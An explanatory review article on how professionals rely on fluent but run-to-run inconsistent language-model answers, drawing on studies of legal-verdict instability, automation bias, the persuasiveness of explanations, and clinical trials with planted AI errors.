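# Professional overreliance on fluent language-model answers, and audits for hidden inconsistency

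## What it means for a model's judgement to be inconsistent

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now ask them for advice on individual cases, such as whether to admit a patient or whether a contract term would hold up in court. The replies usually read well and give reasons, but the same model, given the same case twice, may recommend admission the first time and discharge the second. Someone who reads only one reply cannot detect this inconsistency.

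In an invented example, two associates at a law firm each ask the firm's AI tool whether the same non-compete clause is enforceable. The clause bars a departing sales manager from working for a competitor for a year. The first associate gets a memo concluding that it is enforceable, because a year is short, the clause covers a single region, and the employer has client lists to protect. The second gets a memo concluding that it is not, because the region includes places where the manager never worked and a confidentiality agreement would have protected the lists. Both memos set out the same legal test and apply it competently. If the supervising partner sees only one of them, the partner cannot tell from reading it that the tool could just as well have produced the other.

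In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked several models hard questions from US appeals cases, repeating each question many times. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties on identical text, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the competing arguments, so a close reading of either one alone would not have exposed the inconsistency.

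### One draw from many possible answers

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses for the next step, so an early pick affects everything after it. A memo that happens to begin its analysis with the breadth of the restriction is more likely to conclude against enforcement than one that begins with the employer's client lists.

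A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, a programming glossary entry, explains that the model divides each score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, gives a small example with three candidate words:

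| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the words' probabilities, but not their order. Halving it squares the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities. For example, "spaceman" is about 2.7 times as likely as "toy" at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5.

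Identical prompts can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always take the top-scoring token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in an older technical reference that results would not be fully deterministic at zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme saw verdicts change at that setting, probably because of how providers' hardware and software run the models. Users of several current models cannot lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. An error message that a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives 1 as the only value the model accepts. A lawyer using a chat window will normally not see the setting at all.

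The user reads one answer sampled from the set of answers the model could have given. Nearly all of those answers may reach the same conclusion in different words when the question is easy, but their conclusions may differ when it is hard.

### Verdicts and how often they change

Differences in wording are harmless if the decision stays the same. An answer's verdict is its decision, such as "admit the patient" or "party 1 should win", without the reasoning around it. Two memos with hardly a sentence in common can have the same verdict, and adding a single "not" to a memo can reverse its verdict.

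Repeat instability means that a model gives different verdicts when it is run more than once on an identical prompt. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure this with stability, the share of repeated runs that return the most common verdict. If a model favours party 2 in 14 of 20 runs and party 1 in the other 6, its stability on that question is 14/20, or 70%. With only two possible verdicts, stability cannot fall below 50%, so 70% is closer to the minimum than to the maximum. If the model's true probability of favouring party 2 is 70%, two associates who each ask once will get opposite verdicts 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

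Colleagues who ask a model the same question rarely word it the same way. Prompts are equivalent if they differ in wording, order or irrelevant detail but should, by professional standards, receive the same verdict. Wording instability means different verdicts, or different rates of each verdict, across equivalent prompts. In a non-compete dispute, changing "resigned" to "was dismissed" looks like a rewording but may alter the legal position, so the two prompts may not be equivalent.

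In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A model judge (a language model that reads or grades the output of another) then checked that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether each version implied the other. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so confidence in their equivalence depends heavily on the human check. Annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs, and agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across the datasets.

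The flip rate is the share of cases in which a change that should not matter alters the verdict, but studies count flips differently. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) compares two versions of each item and counts the items on which the decision differs, whether or not either decision was correct. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases gets a different yes-or-no answer from the original. Adding paraphrases can raise this second count but never lower it, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions were tested.

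A model that changes its verdict on identical text will also change it on reworded text, even though the wording may not be the cause. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) separates the two effects using vignettes, which are short written cases for testing a clinician, a lawyer or a model. The researchers ran every version ten times, including an unchanged one, and found the usual verdict on the unchanged text. They measured wording instability as how much more often the reworded versions departed from that verdict than the unchanged one did. If 10% of identical reruns and 12% of reworded runs depart from it, the wording accounts for two of the twelve percentage points. Faghih and colleagues addressed the same problem by removing chance from the choice of tokens.

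The vignette study also included versions with the ethical stakes reversed, where the verdict should change, and the flip rate rose sharply for these. A consistency audit, a planned test that submits repeated and equivalent prompts and measures how often the verdict changes, needs a control like this. Otherwise a model that ignored the facts of the case would get a perfect score.

### Consistency, correctness, confidence and fluency

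A model's judgement is consistent if it gives the same verdict across repeated and equivalent prompts, and correct if that verdict is right. The two are easy to confuse because, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, a perfectly accurate model is necessarily consistent. A consistent model can still give wrong verdicts.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models medical exam questions, each worded five ways. Google's Gemma 2, a very small model, had the highest consistency scores and the lowest accuracy. On 77 of 200 questions in one exam set, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings, which Hariprasad calls "reliable incorrectness". The relationship between consistency and accuracy seems to depend on model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based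 Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the two moved in opposite directions among smaller models (a correlation of −0.51) and rose together among larger ones (0.79). For a large model, then, consistency is some evidence of accuracy on average over many questions, but it doesn't establish that the answer to a doctor's particular question is correct.

The table describes an invented patient with chest pain who needed to be admitted, as later tests show. The doctor reads only one reply, and the run counts are the results she would have seen if she had asked the same question 20 times.

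| | The reply she reads is right | The reply she reads is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 20 of 20 runs recommend admission | 20 of 20 runs recommend discharge |
| Inconsistent | 14 of 20 runs recommend admission, and she reads one of the 14 | 14 of 20 runs recommend admission, and she reads one of the other 6 |

The two cells in the bottom row have the same model and the same patient, and differ only by chance. The doctor cannot tell from one reply which of the four cells she is in.

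Average accuracy doesn't reveal inconsistency, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on a set of factual questions. Its accuracy was 52.3% on the original wordings and 52.7% when they took the most common result across all wordings of each question. Yet the result for the original wording differed from the most common one on 16% of the questions, and on 31% the wordings did not all produce the same result.

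Stated confidence is how certain an answer sounds or claims to be, as in "clearly unenforceable" or "90% sure". It describes a single answer, whereas stability describes the spread of verdicts over many, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish the two. The model samples the word "clearly" in the same way as the rest of the memo, so it could have appeared in both associates' memos. Stated confidence is also not a good guide to correctness. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that the models of that time were imperfect at predicting their own tendency to assert legal falsehoods with confidence.

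Fluency is how easily an answer reads and how well argued it seems, whether or not it is right. The two non-compete memos are equally fluent, but at most one of them correctly predicts what a given court would do.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong or poorly supported. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that the term refers to what people do, not how they feel. For example, a lawyer may distrust the tool but still paste its conclusion into a letter to meet a deadline.

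Definitions in the research literature mostly cover wrong answers and decisions that nobody should have handed to a machine. The words "poorly supported" also cover the lower left cell of the table. A doctor who admits the patient based on that one reply has made the right decision, but by the same habit would have sent the patient home in 6 runs out of 20. The opposite failure, underreliance, is ignoring good advice.

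Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The idea predates language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work on aviation and task monitoring in which users of ordinary automated systems both acted on incorrect advice (errors of commission) and overlooked problems the system had failed to flag (errors of omission).

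Medicine has examples of errors of both commission and omission. For commission, *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs. For omission, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that raises alerts about unsafe prescriptions. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no software. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, which shows why people kept using such systems, but incorrect support increased errors by 86.6%.

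A language model's memo can lead a reader to miss something by leaving it out, and this is harder to spot afterwards than an alarm that failed to sound. If one run omits a filing deadline that another run would have mentioned, someone who reads only the first has no prompt to look for it.

To measure the bias, researchers need to know what the professional thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI advice, describes the usual method, which is to count the cases in which a person's first judgement was correct but wrong advice from the system led them to change it.

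### Why professionals are a special case

A doctor or lawyer is legally and ethically responsible for a decision, whatever the tool advised. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, argues that errors of commission and omission both inappropriately shift responsibility from clinical judgement to the algorithm. This shift can happen without anyone choosing it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* imagines a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults its new AI system about a patient with chest pain. The article questions whether "the system advises and the professional decides" accurately describes this situation.

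Professions also disapprove of decisions made by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe how Virginia's supreme court permanently removed a judge, James Shull, from the bench after he resolved a child custody case with a coin toss. A lawyer who relies on one sampled verdict is acting less brazenly and probably doesn't know that chance was involved. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme write that most lawyers, judges and law clerks assume these tools are deterministic, like most other software.

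Many professional questions have no answer key. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, starts from the natural demand that identical questions get identical answers, but recognizes that several legal answers may be viable and that human lawyers would disagree. The questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used all come from cases in which one judge dissented, so for some of them a 14-to-6 split may merely reflect a close question. Even then, a colleague who thought the question close could say so, and the client would know to settle or to redraft the clause. The associate's memo gives a single verdict with its reasons, and a reader would have to ask again to see that the question is close. Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance is harder to detect where no clear benchmark exists. Inconsistency can be detected without one, since anyone can see two opposite verdicts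 on the same clause without knowing which is right.

Finally, professionals get feedback late or never. Most non-compete clauses will not reach a judge, because the employee complies, the parties settle, or the employer doesn't sue. A patient sent home in error may go to a different hospital. Even when professionals do learn the outcome, it bears only on the answer they received, and they still don't see the other answers the tool might have given.

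## Why readers believe a fluent answer

A supervising partner reviewing a single non-compete memo usually can't check its conclusion directly. The partner will probably decide whether to accept it based on whether the memo gives reasons, how thorough they seem and whether they fit together. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment mostly with trivia and exam questions, because they know the right answers and can count how often people accept a wrong one.

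### What an explanation does to the reader

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, along with replies from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some replies gave only an answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Participants gave their own answer after reading Theta's and were not told during the test how they had done.

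| Share of participants who agreed with Theta | Bare answer | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. The smaller rise is less certain because Kim and colleagues report no separate statistical test for it. Agreement in the bottom row started high because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers in general, but it can be used to compare kinds of reply.

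Explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to know more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it explained the answer. With an explanation, their average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated explained answers as about equally well justified whether they were wrong (5.51) or right (5.52).

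The drop in follow-up questions makes inconsistency harder to notice, because a doctor who is satisfied with the first reply has no reason to ask again.

### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

More confidence would do no harm if readers placed it mainly in the right answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. A model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option, and the researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Users don't normally see this number. The 301 participants saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

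The researchers then compared readers with models in two ways. The first was calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged these differences:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

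Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If readers give the answers in a bin a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the error for that bin is 0.3. For all three models in the study, readers had a larger calibration error than the model did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

The second comparison measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, depending on the model, while readers' confidence scored only 59% to 60%.

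Another experiment varied the length of the explanation. Some participants read a long version (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some a short one (34 words), and some only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination between correct and incorrect answers did not improve (54% for long explanations and 57% for the bare phrase). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy.

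All three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old. A newer model would get more of these questions right, so high confidence would be more justified on average, but an answer's length would not obviously become a better guide to whether it is right.

These participants were not foolish to defer to the model. Most had no specialist knowledge of the exam topics, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, whereas the model's answers to the same questions were right in 39%. Both studies suggest that people who can't judge an answer's substance judge it by how it looks.

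### Mixed results from 2026

More recent experiments support part of this account and complicate the rest. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

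The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. However, participants who read neutral explanations agreed with the model's predictions more often than those who saw predictions alone. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive had no clear effect on agreement and slowed people down. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. If so, a plain, competent explanation can increase reliance without persuasive language.

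*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would mostly struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

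Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 58.0% when they also read an explanation arguing for it. Acceptance of right answers rose more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% when they also read the explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgements. The main text reports no significance tests.

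One group read the model's reasoning trace, the long working text it generates before answering. These traces look like an expert's step-by-step solution. Participants who said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer accepted that answer 86.7% of the time, and about 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, although the readers in its experiments were language models.

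Across the experiments with people, explanations tend to make readers go along with the answer, though how much varies with the task. Whether this does harm on balance depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right 95% of the time, the extra agreement would mostly be with right answers. The more lasting problem is that the explanation does little to help the reader pick out the 5% that are wrong.

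### Contradictions within one answer and between two

Some features of an answer, such as sources, made people more careful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an answer that had no explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised it for right ones. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had supplied sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. These sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones might have the opposite effect by making an answer look more trustworthy.

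Contradictions also make readers more cautious. One of Theta's replies put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it did not.

That comparison is weaker than the others in the study. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. In all three, the contradictory detail also pointed to the right answer. Someone who did the division for Brazil would learn both that Theta was unreliable and that the answer was no. Even with that help, about seven in ten agreed with Theta.

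In a smaller study by the same team, sixteen participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions, and could send as many messages as they liked. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, the participant's final answer matched it. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. Several participants said they became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer, or more confident when it kept giving the same one.

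The following argument is an inference that these experiments did not measure. Readers can sometimes catch a contradiction within one answer because both halves are in front of them, but a reader who sees only one of two conflicting answers cannot notice the conflict. If the Tesla user had stopped at the first reply, the date of 2008 would have looked as solid as any other.

Models write one word at a time, which probably makes this worse. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that models give overconfident explanations partly because, after producing an answer this way, they continue with text that makes it look likely. Two memos can therefore contradict each other on every important point while each is coherent, which would explain why the legal expert found nothing unsound in the opposite answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected.

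Better writing could therefore also make instability harder to notice. Readers have less reason to suspect a model that never mixes up its population figures. If its answers to hard questions still vary from run to run, those readers have lost one of the few cues that led people to ask again.

### What changes when people learn the right answer

If readers can't judge a single answer well, they might still learn from experience which tools to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In most conditions, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for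 a particular answer, correct or incorrect. The first four conversations gave the model a track record, and the fifth tested how much influence it had.

The third experiment was the hardest test for the model. For each participant's final conversation, the researchers picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model changed participants' minds.

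| | Model was right in the first four conversations | Model was wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people became much warier of the model that had always been wrong. Without it, that model talked 48% of them out of a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38% for the good advisor. People failed to tell the two apart, and since the difference is not statistically significant, there is no sign that they trusted the bad advisor more. In an earlier experiment, participants had been unsure of their answer to the final question, and without feedback the two advisors persuaded 89% and 90% of them.

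Conversation accounted for much of the effect. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who got only a one-line message with the advisor's answer changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern with written explanations, which people believed more when they were longer.

Participants trusted the model from the first conversation, and their trust fell only when feedback showed that it had been wrong. In the third experiment's earlier conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the model came round to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. They were therefore resisting some of its errors, but by the final question they were no more wary of the model. Even a low opinion of the model protected people only partly. Participants in the first experiment, who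 did get feedback, rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still adopted its answer to the final question 61% of the time.

These models were told to persuade and allowed to state falsehoods, which would not normally be true of a doctor's or lawyer's tool. It is unclear which way this biases the result. A model told to defend a false answer argues harder for it, but sometimes concedes or makes an implausible claim, and an unintentional error might be more convincing. Participants also had no money at stake. Jones and colleagues describe the effects in their first experiment as a high-water mark for what models can do under certain conditions.

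The contrast between the table's two rows matters more here than the size of any one figure. Professionals are mostly in the situation shown in the bottom row, because they find out late or never whether the advice was right.

### Form without basis

These findings support a broader argument that language models reproduce the form of expert judgement without its basis. When a lawyer's memo sets out the right legal test, applies it to the facts and deals with the obvious objection, a reader can reasonably infer that the lawyer understands the problem, because few people could otherwise write such a memo. A language model has learned from vast numbers of expert texts, and developers have usually trained it further on the kinds of answer that people prefer. It can therefore produce a similar memo whether or not it has any basis for the conclusion. On this view, readers make the same inference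 about a model that they would make about a human author, even though it is unreliable for models.

Two studies provide evidence that readers make this inference. In the smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants with a strong technical background firmly rejected this, and one of them said ChatGPT was merely "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They said the same in only 56.5% of cases about the reasoning traces, which the answering model had generated while working towards its answer.

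The strongest reply is that models do have a basis for their answers, but it doesn't reach the reader. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, which would be hard to explain if the models had learned only how experts sound. Steyvers and colleagues also cite research showing that, once people have made a choice, they overrate the option they picked and underrate the ones they rejected. A human expert's written reasons may likewise come after the verdict, and we don't usually conclude that the expert had no basis for it.

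This reply refutes the claim that there is nothing behind the text, at least for questions with settled answers. It is uncertain whether a model's probabilities would be as informative about the enforceability of a non-compete clause, since Steyvers and colleagues tested only multiple-choice and short trivia questions. But overreliance requires only a weaker claim, which still holds, that readers can't tell from an answer's form how much is behind it. The models' probabilities ranked the answers correctly about three times in four, while readers of the same answers did only slightly better than guessing.

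### Whether expertise protects the reader

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people or students, and none had a patient or a client. Jones and colleagues recruited psychology undergraduates for three of their four experiments, and most of the other studies used paid online participants from the general public. A cardiologist reading advice about chest pain can draw on knowledge that someone reading about the population of Brazil does not have. Trials with physicians are a better guide to how much that knowledge helps.

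Existing results offer some hints. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged bare answers correctly 80.0% of the time, whereas the rest did no better than chance. Jones and colleagues found something similar when they pooled their experiments. Arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood gave a model almost no advantage when the participant was 50% sure of the opposite answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the participant was 90% sure of it. Most of this advantage arose because participants who were confident in the right answer were harder to mislead.

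People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at resisting the model in experiments by Jones and colleagues, and no better at judging its answers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. This is weak evidence about professionals, because undergraduates' self-ratings are a poor guide to how a specialist with 20 years of practice would perform. Enjoyment of effortful thinking predicted resistance better than self-rated knowledge did, but its effect was small.

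Knowing the answer to the particular question seems to protect readers from wrong answers more than knowing the field does. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs admission will probably notice when a model recommends discharge, but has little need to ask. Doctors and lawyers are more likely to consult a model about cases they are unsure of. If the model's verdict also varies from run to run on those cases, as the hard appeals questions suggest, professionals will be least able to catch a wrong answer in the cases where they most need to.

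## How clinicians, lawyers and other professionals rely on model answers

Most American doctors and lawyers now use AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who weren't sure which applications their practice offered. The survey asked about AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many physicians use language models, but most of the common applications involve summarising or writing text.

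| Physicians who use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Few physicians openly use AI as a diagnostic aid. More ask it to summarize research and standards of care, but these summaries can also affect decisions about individual patients. For example, a physician who asks when to admit patients with chest pain may use the answer to decide whether to admit a current patient.

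Lawyers report similar levels of use. In autumn 2025, the legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals and found that nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. Their top uses included legal research, correspondence, and creating or summarising documents. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports the highest figure, 83%, from a survey of more than 700 lawyers. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares could be somewhat lower.

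Training has not kept up with the use of AI. The D.C. Bar cites the 8am data showing that 54% of law firms have no structured AI training. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source.

Surveys measure how many people use AI but reveal little about how far they trust its answers. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free apps on their own devices. Their most common clinical use was asking for possible diagnoses in unclear cases. Nine also used it to check a view they had already formed. One explained that a hospital doctor can simply call a senior colleague, whereas a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask the AI.

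Fourteen of the 17 insisted the decision remained theirs, but three admitted a model's output had strongly swayed them or come close to it. Most had seen a model give incorrect information or invent references, and they usually checked answers against guidelines and their own knowledge.

### Wrong advice in clinical experiments

Doctors can't report how often they follow bad advice if they never find out that it was bad, so experimenters plant errors in the advice. The most direct test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run from Lahore, Pakistan, in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

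Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read GPT-4o's advice on each case. Half of them got the advice as the model had written it. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know who had received which advice then graded the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The preprint gives these results:

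| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than simple subtraction would give. They also average over all six cases, although both groups had the same advice on three of them. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

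The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Correct advice might have helped a physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone, so the two groups would differ even if physicians ignored the flawed advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from flawed advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial shows training did not prevent the effect in this group, but not whether training reduced it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a way to reduce the effect.

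For the problem of inconsistency, though, wrong advice should be compared with good advice, because a model may give one doctor the right answer and another the wrong one. The Lahore trial gives a rough estimate of how much worse doctors do with the wrong answer. The estimate is rough because researchers wrote the errors, and a model's own mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

Experience seems to protect doctors, though studies disagree about how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of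 them. The residents then chose between biopsy, more imaging, early follow-up and ordinary annual screening.

Sánchez reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it and used no language model. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

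| Share of correct decisions | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written reports, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written reports, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong advice lowered even the most experienced radiologists' scores by 37 points, yet it barely affected the advanced residents. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents had a written description of the findings, from which a well-trained reader can work out what to do, and the false risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones. The radiologists had to judge images, and the system advising them had just been right ten times in a row. The residents'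 study was also small. In its most alarming result, early-stage residents managed 92% of malignant cases correctly with good advice and 48% with bad advice, but those percentages represent only 23 and 12 answers out of 25.

The early-stage residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, but still made far worse decisions. Their mild doubt apparently wasn't enough to make them set the advice aside. Advanced residents rated the wrong estimates 1 out of 5.

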